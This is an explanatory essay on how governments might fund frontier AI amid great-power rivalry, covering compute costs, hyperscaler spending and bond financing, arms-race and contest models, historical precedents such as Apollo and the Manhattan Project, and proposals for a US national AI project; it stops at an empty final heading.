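# Government funding of frontier AI under great-power competition, and the limits set by borrowing costs

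## What frontier AI costs and how governments raise money

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Private companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do most of that work and pay for most of it. Governments take an interest because the models matter for military and economic strength, and because no large state wants a rival to have better ones. A government that wanted a national AI project, meaning a programme it starts and largely pays for itself, would have to fund it through taxes, cuts to other spending, or borrowing. It would have to weigh the pressure to keep up with rivals against the interest on its debt, and that balance depends first of all on how much the project would cost.

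### Where the money goes

Most of the cost of frontier AI is compute, the chips and computing time used to train and run the models. Researchers use some of it for experiments to test designs before committing to a large model. The final training run then uses a large cluster of chips for weeks or months to produce the model that the company releases. After the release, the company needs more chips to run the model for customers, which is called inference.

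The quoted cost of a frontier model often covers only the final training run, which leaves out most of the spending on development. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only some $500 million went on final runs. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that OpenAI never released. A finance ministry that budgeted only for the final run would therefore have covered about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute. At two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took about 23 and 12 per cent of research compute. A latecomer might need fewer experiments because it can copy what worked for the leaders. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's,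 and three companies are too few to settle the question.

Frontier AI has become much more expensive since 2024. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as in the first half of 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. About $2.4 billion of that went to serving paying customers and at least $5.9 billion to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's bill for the third quarter alone was nearly $10 billion, or close to $40 billion a year at that pace. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

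Staff cost much less than compute. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. If each cost $1 million a year, a round number used only for illustration, the payroll would be $5.3 billion, compared with about $40 billion for compute.

The annual cost of staying at the frontier also rises each year, by a factor of between 2 and 3.5 according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Even at the low end of that range, a fixed annual government budget that matched the leaders' spending in the first year would equal a quarter of their spending in the third.

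Engineers measure data centres by the electric power they can supply to the chips. Epoch AI estimates that a typical American data centre of one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Another of its estimates is $44 billion per gigawatt, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Epoch AI converts each purchase into a yearly charge that covers both wear and the return investors expect. The charge is 24 cents for every dollar of servers and networking but 13 cents for every dollar of building, because chips wear out or become outdated much sooner than buildings do. On that basis, the whole data centre costs about $8.5 billion a year, 60 per cent of it for servers. The yearly cost is about $13 billion if the chips stay useful for three years and about $7 billion if they stay useful for seven.

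Electricity is a small part of the cost here. Epoch AI's inputs (8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, an average draw of 71 per cent of capacity, and 14 per cent on top for cooling and other overheads) imply a power bill of about $0.6 billion a year. Getting connected to the grid is the harder problem. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, modelled a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. In the United States, a one-year delay reduced the centre's lifetime value of roughly $10 billion by about $550 million, while doubling the price of electricity reduced it by $441 million. The study estimates that it usually takes 24 months to go from approval to running chips in the United States, and 42 in Germany. Governments can therefore help their AI industries partly by shortening queues for permits and grid connections, which requires very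 little borrowing.

### Who pays now

The largest spenders are the hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres. Their capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres, chips and power supply. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year before, by the count of Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. Their plans for the full year rose between January and October:

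| Company | 2026 capex, as planned in January | 2026 capex, as planned in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

In June, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated the year's spending by the biggest American technology companies at roughly $670 billion, or about 2 per cent of US GDP. The October plans equal about 2.2 per cent of US GDP. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also expect companies and governments worldwide to spend almost $1 trillion on data centres in 2026.

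Some published percentages are lower because they measure something narrower. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 1.4 per cent of GDP for the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 per cent. That figure covers only investment inside the United States, and it counts computer purchases only to the extent that they exceed their pre-boom trend. The companies' own capex includes data centres abroad and spending that has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud arm, for example, accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter. Goldman Sachs estimates AI investment in the United States at just under $600 billion for 2026.

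*The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026) reports that analysts expect hyperscalers' capital spending to be roughly 3 per cent of GDP in every year from 2027 to 2029. The telecoms boom of the late 1990s peaked at 1.2 per cent, and the American housing boom at 6.6 per cent in 2005.

For a long time the hyperscalers could pay for all this from the cash their businesses brought in, but that is now ending. Capex at the four companies plus Oracle had been growing by about 70 per cent a year and operating cash flow by 23 per cent, and Epoch AI calculated that capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow, the cash left over after capex. For the four companies in the table, free cash flow over twelve months fell to $62 billion from $209 billion a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's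 figures.

Bonds cover much of the gap. Reuters' *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record high* reports that the five companies had sold more than $370 billion of them in 2026 by early November, about a fifth of all bonds from American companies with good credit ratings. Goldman Sachs analysts estimate that bonds fund roughly 35 per cent of capex. The German article *KI-Anleihen* cites a lower count from the rating agency Fitch, $277 billion by 11 November. By that count, sales were $108 billion in 2025 and less than $50 billion a year up to 2024. By the autumn of 2026, lenders had begun to ask some of these companies for higher returns.

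AI companies that rent their compute draw on other sources of funding. Amazon has put about $18 billion into Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, Hindustan Times reports, and both also rent computing power to it. As of its amended filing, Anthropic had committed $895.4 billion to future purchases and leases, nearly all for compute. Adding these figures to hyperscaler capex would count some hardware twice, because chips that Google buys and rents to Anthropic appear both as Google's investment and as Anthropic's expense.

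Some of the borrowing is indirect. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal in which a special-purpose company borrows up to $34.5 billion to buy Google-designed chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years, and repays the lenders from the rent. Broadcom, a chipmaker that gains from the sale, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75 per cent interest on the largest protected slice but wanted 8.5 per cent on the unprotected one. The protected lenders are also repaid first, so Broadcom's promise lowers the rate by at most the difference of 2.75 percentage points, or $660 million a year on a $24 billion slice.

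### How a government raises money

Governments, unlike companies, can tax people. If a government raises taxes to pay for data centres, taxpayers bear the cost immediately. If it cuts other programmes, the people who relied on them lose out. Both usually need a vote in the legislature, and the people affected know exactly what they have lost. Borrowing spreads the cost over many years, and over people who cannot yet vote.

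Governments borrow mainly by selling bonds, which are promises to pay fixed sums on fixed dates. Suppose the US Treasury wants to sell $40 billion of ten-year bonds. It holds an auction in which banks, funds and other bidders state how much they want to buy and the lowest yield, or annual return, they would accept. The Treasury takes the lowest bids first and works upwards until it has sold all $40 billion. Every winning bidder gets the highest yield accepted. Say this is 5 per cent, close to the 4.98 per cent that *Unternehmensanleihen* gives for ten-year Treasuries on 20 November 2026. A buyer of $1,000 of bonds would then receive $25 every six months for ten years, and the $1,000 back at the end.

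The buyer can sell the bond to somebody else before then. If new bonds pay 6 per cent a year later, nobody will give $1,000 for an old one that pays $50 a year, so its price falls to about $930. At that price the new owner also earns 6 per cent, partly from the interest and partly from getting $1,000 at the end. The first buyer bears the loss. The Treasury still pays $50 a year, so old debt keeps its old rate however far yields move.

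At the end of the ten years, the Treasury owes the $1,000. Governments usually repay such debt by selling a new bond rather than by using taxes, and a change in yields affects the budget when they refinance in this way. A state that borrowed $100 billion for AI at 5 per cent would pay $5 billion a year for ten years and still owe the $100 billion. Refinancing at 7 per cent would raise the interest to $7 billion a year, while refinancing at 3 per cent would lower it to $3 billion. Governments owe debts with terms from a few weeks to thirty years, and some of this debt is always falling due, so a rise in yields feeds into the total interest bill over several years.

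This kind of debt is poorly suited to buying AI hardware. Google estimates that its servers and networking equipment have a useful life of about six years. On that schedule, a government that bought chips with a ten-year bond would have to replace them four years before the bond fell due. If it borrowed again to do so, it would be paying interest on two generations of chips while using only one.

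A made-up country illustrates the remaining terms. Its GDP is $1,000 billion, and in one year its government collects $200 billion and spends $230 billion. The deficit is the $30 billion shortfall. The government pays its lenders $22 billion in interest and receives $2 billion in interest on loans it has made, so its net interest is $20 billion. The primary balance is revenue minus spending with net interest left out, and here it is minus $10 billion. Debt held by the public is what the government owes to lenders outside itself, so it excludes, for instance, bonds held by the state's own pension fund. If this debt was $600 billion at the start of the year, the deficit raises it to about $630 billion, or 63 per cent of GDP.

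Bond traders measure changes in yields in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point. A rise from 5 to 5.25 per cent is 25 basis points, and it adds $250 million a year to the interest on $100 billion of new debt.

The term premium is the extra yield that lenders demand for holding a long bond instead of a series of short ones. If lenders expect to earn an average of 4.4 per cent a year by buying a new one-year bond every year for a decade, and a ten-year bond yields 5 per cent, the term premium is 60 basis points. It compensates them for the risk that inflation or interest rates turn out higher than they expected. Economists cannot observe what lenders expect, so they have to estimate the premium, and their estimates differ.

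### Forms of state support

A government can also pay for part of a private buildout. The main ways of doing so differ in when public money leaves the treasury and in whether any of it comes back:

- A grant is money that the company keeps.
- In a purchase the state gets something for its money, such as computing time or the use of a model, and the seller gets income that it can borrow against.
- A loan returns to the state with interest, provided the company survives.
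- A loan guarantee is a promise to repay a lender if the borrower does not, much like Broadcom's promise to Anthropic's lenders, and it may cost nothing at all or the whole sum.
- A share purchase makes the state a part-owner, which gains or loses as the company's value changes.
- Tax relief lets a company keep money that it would otherwise owe.

An announced total may combine several kinds of support. A government could announce a $1 billion grant and a $10 billion guarantee as an $11 billion programme, but only the grant is certain to cost taxpayers its full amount.

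The private figures already reflect some tax relief. Epoch AI's model of a data centre sets sales tax at zero because most American states exempt the equipment. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that losing the usual state incentives would cost a 100-megawatt data centre about $338 million over its life, or some 3 per cent of its value. They conclude that only a very large subsidy would change where companies build, because computing hardware makes up most of the capital cost and sells at similar prices everywhere.

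## How a rival's spending changes what a government will spend

If a country's companies plan to spend more than $700 billion in one year, much of it on data centres, its government could leave frontier AI to them. The usual argument for adding public money is that a rival state might get ahead. Two models, one from the study of arms races and one from economics, help to judge how much a rival's spending should influence a government's own, and how borrowing costs affect that decision.

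### Richardson's arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician and meteorologist, tried to put the causes of war into equations. His model of an arms race, in the form that Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, give it, follows the spending of two countries:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

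Here x and y are the two countries' spending, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which it changes. The constant k measures how strongly the first country reacts to the second's spending, and l measures the second's reaction to the first's. The constants a and b measure how much the burden of its own spending restrains each country. The terms g and h represent hostility, which pushes a country to arm even if its rival spends nothing.

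Spending stops changing when both right-hand sides equal zero, which happens at x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl). If ab is greater than kl, spending settles at those levels from any starting point. If hostility is positive and kl is at least as large as ab, the countries' restraint is too weak to offset their reactions to each other, and spending grows without limit.

Suppose two hypothetical countries have burden coefficients (a and b) of 0.4 and reaction coefficients (k and l) of 0.2, and hostility alone would raise each budget by $20 billion a year. A country that ignored its rival would settle at $50 billion, where the burden of spending (0.4 × $50 billion) offsets the $20 billion increase. Because each country reacts to the other, both settle at $100 billion. If the reaction coefficients rise to 0.3, both settle at $200 billion. At 0.4, two countries that start with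 equal budgets each add $20 billion every year indefinitely.

The effect of borrowing costs belongs in a and b. If the first country's finances worsen and a rises from 0.4 to 0.5, its spending settles at $75 billion instead of $100 billion. The second country's spending settles at $87.5 billion, although its own finances have not changed, because it has less rival spending to match.

Faria and Martynyuk add a delay, so that each country reacts late to its rival and to its own burden. For two identical countries, the longest delay that still lets the race settle is π/(2(a + k)), or about 2.6 years in the example. With a longer delay, each country alternately builds too much and cuts too much, by a wider margin each time, even though ab is greater than kl. The example's numbers are invented, but delays of this length are realistic for AI, given how long data centres take to build.

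Researchers have had limited success in finding Richardson's pattern in real budgets. Even for the Cold War, the results are ambiguous and depend on the exact form of the equations. India and Pakistan are among the few pairs with some consistent evidence for the pattern, though the Carnegie Endowment (2012) noted that studies of this pair also disagree. Sheikh and Aslam point out in *Is There an Arms Race Between Pakistan and India?* that the model also simplifies by treating each country as one actor with one uniform weapon.

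Frontier AI fits that simplification badly, because companies do most of the spending and need several scarce inputs at once. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) presents a causal diagram in which a rival's AI power prompts a state to invest, as in Richardson's equations. Shortages of chips, electricity, water or skilled staff then slow the growth, and each takes a different amount of time to relieve. One of these shortages would probably limit a runaway race before money did, and further budget increases would then mostly raise the price of chips.

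### A contest for a prize

Richardson's countries react to each other without asking what their money will get them. Economists have a model in which they do ask. Suppose that leadership in AI is worth V to whichever of two states wins it and nothing to the loser. State i spends xᵢ, state j spends xⱼ, and i wins with probability xᵢ/(xᵢ + xⱼ), as if each dollar bought a lottery ticket. Each dollar that i spends costs it cᵢ. Its expected gain is then

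V·xᵢ/(xᵢ + xⱼ) − cᵢxᵢ

One more dollar raises i's chance of winning by xⱼ/(xᵢ + xⱼ)². The state goes on spending until that rise, multiplied by V, only just covers the cost of the dollar, so it stops where V·xⱼ/(xᵢ + xⱼ)² = cᵢ. State j stops where V·xᵢ/(xᵢ + xⱼ)² = cⱼ. Dividing one condition by the other gives cᵢxᵢ = cⱼxⱼ, which means that both states bear the same full cost. Putting xⱼ = cᵢxᵢ/cⱼ back into i's condition gives

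xᵢ = V·cⱼ/(cᵢ + cⱼ)²

and a chance of winning of cⱼ/(cᵢ + cⱼ). Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation*, reach the same spending formula as a special case of a contest with more players, who may also value the prize differently.

If the prize is worth $2 trillion, the results are as follows:

| Cost per dollar to i and j | i spends | j spends | i's chance of winning |
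|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | $500 billion | $500 billion | 50% |
| 1.25 and 1 | $395 billion | $494 billion | 44% |
| 1.25 and 1.25 | $400 billion | $400 billion | 50% |

When only i's borrowing cost rises, i cuts its spending by about a fifth and j cuts by about 1 per cent. Because 1.25 × 395 is again 494, i pays nearly as much as before for a smaller chance of winning. When costs rise for both, both spend less and neither's chance falls. A government therefore has much more reason to worry about high borrowing costs if its rival does not face them too.

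In the model, with a cost of 1, i's best reply to its rival's budget is √(V·xⱼ) − xⱼ. If the rival spends $100 billion, i should spend about $347 billion. Against $500 billion it should spend $500 billion, but against $1 trillion only $414 billion, and against $2 trillion nothing, because the chance of winning no longer repays the expense. In Richardson's equations, a state always responds to a rival's higher spending by spending more, whereas in the contest it does so only up to a point and then spends less. A state that hoped to deter a rival by announcing its spending would therefore need to announce a very large amount, since a moderate one might only lead the rival to spend more.

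In other contest models, too, rivals spend the most when the race is close. Koubi's *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements* (1998) found that states put the most into a new weapon when they are level, and that both increase their efforts when the follower catches up. In Nti's *Rent-seeking with asymmetric valuations*, both sides spend more when the prize becomes more valuable to the underdog, but the underdog spends less when it becomes more valuable to the favourite.

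When three states compete, one may spend nothing. In the formula of Díaz-García and colleagues, this happens when a state's cost, divided by the value it puts on the prize, is at least as large as the sum of the other two states' ratios. For example, if all three value the prize equally and two have costs of 1, a third with a cost of 2 spends nothing. Many governments seem to be in that position. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, most of the G20 had a budget line for AI under national control by 2026, but only a handful of countries had the compute, data, talent and capital to build competitive frontier models. Much of what governments label as AI spending therefore cannot be an attempt to come first.

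### What a public dollar costs

c is the total cost, in today's money, of spending one dollar, whereas the yield on government bonds is a cost per year. Suppose a government borrows $100 billion at 5 per cent and never repays the principal. It pays $5 billion a year forever, and an investor who could earn 5 per cent elsewhere would value those payments at $100 billion, so c is 1. If yields everywhere rise to 7 per cent, a new loan of the same size costs $7 billion a year, but those payments are also worth $100 billion because investors can now earn 7 per cent elsewhere. So c is still 1, although the annual budget is tighter. Part of a yield may also just compensate lenders for expected inflation, which shrinks the real value of the debt.

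The right measure for c is the cost of public funds, which is the full cost to society of one more dollar of government spending, including the harm done by the taxes or higher interest rates needed to finance it. Taxes do harm beyond the money they collect because people work, hire or invest less to avoid them. If collecting a dollar does 25 cents of such harm, c is 1.25 regardless of the government's borrowing rate. Higher bond yields can raise c indirectly, since they require higher taxes each year and the harm usually grows faster than the tax.

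Borrowing can also make a state's other debt more expensive. Suppose a government already owes $10 trillion, and borrowing another $100 billion raises all its yields by one basis point. Once it has refinanced the old debt, it pays an extra $1 billion a year on it, on top of the $5 billion of interest on the new loan. The extra interest counts towards c only to the extent that it goes to foreign lenders or requires harmful taxes. c also includes the private investment that the loan crowds out and the lost room to borrow in a war or a recession. Two governments that pay the same yield can therefore have quite different values of c, and c will probably be higher for the one with more debt.

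### How much there is to win

Spending in the contest is proportional to V, so it depends heavily on whether the loser gets any of the benefits of AI leadership. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, or pause. The winner's advantage has a value between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the winner takes everything. Lowering it from 1 to 0.7 makes a joint pause stable at a lower level of perceived harm from losing control of the technology. Similarly, in the spending model, if the loser still gets benefits worth 30 per cent of the winner's, only the other 70 per cent depends on winning, and each state in the example spends $350 billion instead of $500 billion.

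*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people at most intellectual work, as close to winner-takes-all. Under some conditions, its players rush to deploy AGI even though they expect to end up worse off, because they expect coming second to be worse still. The paper finds that an agreement to share enough of the prize would remove the rush. In both papers, the race weakens as the winner's share of the prize shrinks, but nobody has measured how large that share really is.

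How a rival's AI spending affects a government's own probably depends on what the AI is for. *Military Technology Races* (Koubi 1999) uses the example of the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American missile-defence programme of the 1980s. Had it succeeded, it might have made Soviet nuclear weapons much less valuable. An AI system with a similar effect would be a comparable prize, but better office software would not, because companies in the losing country could buy it or use a slightly worse version.

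Dividing a prize into several smaller ones does not by itself reduce spending. Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026) study rivals who compete on many fronts in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players*. In the simple model with equal costs, if the $2 trillion prize is split into four prizes of $500 billion, each state spends $125 billion on each, for the same total of $500 billion as before. Spending falls only if the loser keeps part of what is at stake.

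If states could copy a rival's AI cheaply, the loser of the race would still get much of the prize. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing AI companies. When they race, they take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. Under a common limit on research, they would take 69 months. If every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the same pace as under the limit. Copying would give states the same reason to spend less. If it halved the time for which a lead was valuable, it would halve V, and each state in the example would spend $250 billion.

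Gan also notes that real companies publish late and keep some research to themselves. A follower that copies a published model still needs compute to run it, and there is little evidence that latecomers can develop models more cheaply. Copying would also come too late if a lead of a few months could secure lasting dominance.

### Whether states can see each other's efforts

A government can only react to spending that it knows about or suspects. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) compares races in which information about capabilities is unknown, private or public. If Koubi is right that states spend most when they are level with their rivals, a state that learned its rival was far behind could spend less, while one that learned its rival was close would spend more.

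The American companies' spending on AI is fairly easy to see because they publish it every quarter. Military programmes and the finances of some Chinese developers are harder to observe. Announcements can also mislead. If a government announces a programme made up mostly of loan guarantees, a rival may respond by spending the full announced sum in cash.

### When companies already pay

The contest model weakens the case for public spending if only a country's total spending counts towards winning, because the government then needs to add only what its companies don't spend. If it wants a total of $500 billion and companies spend $300 billion, it adds $200 billion. If companies spend $500 billion or more, it adds nothing. Each private dollar up to that total replaces a public dollar that would have cost the country c.

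On this reasoning the United States would have little cause to pay for frontier AI. Four companies plan capital spending of about 2.2 per cent of GDP in 2026. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) put the peak cost of the Manhattan Project at 0.4 per cent of GDP, equivalent to about $122 billion a year in the 2025 economy. At the height of the Apollo programme, NASA's entire budget was 0.8 per cent, or about $244 billion. Berg and Ho also used the chipmaker Nvidia's sales to project American spending on AI hardware, and got about $230 billion a year without a state project.

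Federal purchases have been tiny compared with private spending. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) observes that companies now seem to have the strongest motivation and ability to build powerful AI in the United States. It mentions military awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These awards could total $800 million, or about 0.1 per cent of what the four hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026.

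The argument holds only if private spending can replace public spending, and often it can't. Companies build what customers will pay for, and not all of their capital spending goes to AI or stays in the country. A government may want secure facilities, or models for military tasks that have no commercial market. A country without hyperscalers also has much less private money to rely on.

Private spending can also fall. If the companies in the example cut their spending from $500 billion to $300 billion because lenders had lost confidence, a government that still wanted $500 billion spent would have to provide the other $200 billion itself, perhaps when its own borrowing had become more expensive. Public money can also replace private money, since a grant for a data centre that a company would have built anyway costs taxpayers money without raising the country's total spending.

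### Who gains from talk of a race

Some critics think that companies invoking the rivalry shape policy more than the rivalry itself does. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, has argued this since 2023, when its *US-China AI Race* described how industry and national security figures used the race with China to resist antitrust and privacy rules and to win more state support for large-scale AI. By 2025 the institute saw appeals to the race supporting direct investment, subsidies and export controls as well. In its account, these appeals bring companies government money, make regulation look harmful to the nation and help to make the firms too strategically important to fail. The institute also points out that Nvidia coined the term "sovereign AI" and sells chips to the governments that want it.

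Glickman, Kak and Myers West also object that, historically, promoting national monopolies has not necessarily made nations more competitive. So even if the race is real, funding the leading companies may be a poor way to win it.

The contest model shows why a supplier might want officials to think the prize is large. If both governments believe a $2 trillion prize is worth $4 trillion, each spends $1 trillion. Their combined spending equals the prize's actual value, and much of it goes to the companies that sell chips and models.

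Export controls are hard to explain if the American government used the race only as a cover for helping its companies. The controls closed off a large market for American AI hardware, and AI Now itself reports that they left Nvidia and Oracle deeply unhappy. Officials also had their own reasons. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the industry's part in spreading the story, but it also describes how, after ChatGPT's release, the idea that AGI was near and would give its first owner lasting dominance became popular in American policy circles. Some of the officials involved had come from research on existential risk.

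A belief can be sincere and still profit the companies that encourage it. AI Now's evidence is strongest on regulation, where companies used the rivalry argument against particular bills, including a federal data protection law and the 2022 antitrust package. The evidence does not show how much winning the competition would be worth, which a government would need to know before spending hundreds of billions of dollars.

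### Four projects and their rivals

American governments have several times paid for large technical projects with a rival in view. Four of them differ greatly in size and in how they ended:

| Project | Cost | Share of GDP | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | $2.2 billion | 0.4% at its peak | Germany |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | $19.4–25.8 billion | 0.4% at its peak | Soviet Union |
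| Strategic Computing Initiative, 1983–93 | About $1 billion | About 0.002% in an average year | Japan |
| Superconducting Super Collider, cancelled in 1993 | About $2 billion spent, of more than $11 billion planned | Less than 0.01% at its peak | European physics laboratories |

From 1939 scientists warned that Germany might be building an atomic bomb, though nobody could see its efforts. President Roosevelt secretly approved an American bomb in January 1942. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* records an early estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. By 1946 the Manhattan Project had cost about 15 times that estimate.

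Secrecy and the war freed the Manhattan Project from the usual budget limits. The Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking questions, and in February 1944 congressional leaders in effect gave the War Department unlimited funding for a project they knew almost nothing about. At its peak the project took only about 1 per cent of federal spending, because the government was already borrowing heavily for the war. Work continued after Germany, the original rival, surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test. The United States used the bomb against Japan in August.

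Apollo was a response to public Soviet successes in space. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and put the first person into space in April 1961. That month, President Kennedy asked whether the United States had a chance of beating the Soviets to the moon. Funding grew tenfold in the programme's first few years, and NASA's own staff grew from about 10,000 in 1960 to nearly 35,000 in 1964 (Dreier 2026, *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*).

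Estimates of Apollo's cost differ because they include different things. The Congressional Research Service gives $19.4 billion. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* reaches $25.8 billion by adding facilities, salaries and overheads. Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo* estimates that a project taking the same share of the economy as the whole lunar effort, including robotic missions and the earlier Gemini flights, would have cost $702 billion in 2019. The four hyperscalers plan to spend slightly more than that in 2026 alone.

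Spending on Apollo peaked in 1966, three years before the first Moon landing. The Planetary Society attributes part of the decline to the fact that developing such a project usually costs more than the flights that follow, but it also calls the level of spending unsustainable. The landing then removed the main reason to continue. *Emerging Technologies, Prestige Motivations and the Dynamics of International Competition* argues that the United States and the Soviet Union were competing for prestige more than for security, and a country can win the prestige of being first only once. NASA's 1973 budget proposal stated that the programme had met its objectives and needed no money for the following year.

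The Strategic Computing Initiative came closest to what governments now mean by AI. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, responded in 1983 with the Initiative, a plan for machine intelligence that included a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help manage naval battles. DARPA spent about $1 billion on it over a decade.

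The American response to Japan's Fifth Generation project was small despite the alarm the project caused. The project was also small, with the Japanese government spending a few hundred million dollars on it. The promised machine intelligence did not arrive. In the late 1980s, new managers at DARPA cut the AI work and moved money towards faster parallel computers. The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without the commercial success its founders had hoped for, and by then it posed little competition to the United States.

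The Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator that the Reagan administration approved in 1987, had the weakest rival. Its supporters argued that it would keep the United States ahead of CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. The estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion to more than $11 billion, and foreign governments did not provide the contributions Washington had counted on. Congress cancelled the collider in October 1993, amid worry over the federal deficit. By then the government had spent about $2 billion and dug part of the tunnel in Texas.

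Worry over deficits made Congress look for something to cut, and the collider neither helped against a feared rival nor had a diplomatic use. The deficit alone does not explain the choice, because the collider's annual funding of roughly half a billion dollars was about 0.2 per cent of that year's deficit of about $255 billion. The space station, which cost much more, survived in the House of Representatives by a single vote that same summer and soon gained a new purpose as a joint project with Russia.

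Manhattan and Apollo were also unusual in their goals and their customer. The Congressional Research Service compares them with federal energy research after the oil crises of the 1970s. Spending on that research peaked at 0.1 per cent of GDP, although President Carter called the effort the moral equivalent of war. Manhattan and Apollo each had a single clear goal, and the government was the only customer. Energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and it had to produce something private buyers wanted.

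A government funding frontier AI faces a rival, as the United States did during Apollo, but AI's goal is less definite and most of its customers are private. No company would have paid for a moon landing, so Apollo could not rely on private money. A government proposing an AI project on Apollo's scale would have to show what the project could add to the companies' spending.

Bond yields are a poor guide to whether a government will fund a large research project. The United States began the Strategic Computing Initiative when ten-year Treasury bonds yielded more than 11 per cent, and cancelled the Super Collider when they yielded a little over 5 per cent.

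## How large a government AI project could be

Since 2024, advisers and researchers have proposed an American AI project modeled on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program, and one widely read forecast treats it as inevitable. Most of these plans include no cost estimate, and they differ widely in how they would divide the cost between taxpayers and investors.

### Four versions of a state project

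The first of 32 recommendations in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Congress set up the Commission in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China. Under the proposal, Congress would authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defense secretary would give AI equipment a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill the government's orders before all others.

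The Commission gave no total. Under its plan the government would be a customer, so companies could own the data centres and borrow against the contracts. The DX rating would cost the Treasury almost nothing, because the burden would fall on the customers whose chips arrived late. The Obsolete Newsletter called the evidence behind the recommendation "threadbare".

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted something much larger in June 2024, in *The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness. He expects the leading AI companies to merge more or less voluntarily into a national effort, a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, and Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. One trillion dollars is about 3 per cent of US GDP in 2026. He thinks formal nationalisation would be unnecessary because the companies could work for the Pentagon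 much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. As a precedent for the spending, he cites the spring of 2020, when Congress went within weeks from near-indifference about Covid to appropriating more than 10 per cent of GDP.

Harris and Harris (2025), who interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year for *America's Superintelligence Project*, doubt that the government could pay for everything. They note that the $300 billion hyperscalers expected to spend in 2025 was already almost a fifth of the federal spending that Congress votes on each year. They would therefore have private investors pay for more capable models in return for a share of the profits from any the project could sell safely, and possibly tax breaks. The government would pay for security, oversight, and research into controlling the systems, which investors have little reason to fund. The Energy Department would probably supervise,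 but most of the specialists they asked, including some inside the government, thought the department would do a poor job of running such a project day to day.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading AI companies. The partners would first promise to buy the next generation of AI chips, since other customers have already ordered the current one. They would then build a cluster, train one frontier model as a pilot, and buy the following generation of chips only if the pilot worked. The US government would mainly contribute land, permits, energy and security, while companies and allied governments would share a cost that Belfield puts in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Belfield thinks full nationalisation is very unlikely, because buying the companies at market price would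 cost trillions and seizing them would bring lawsuits and political opposition.

### The forecasts in December 2026

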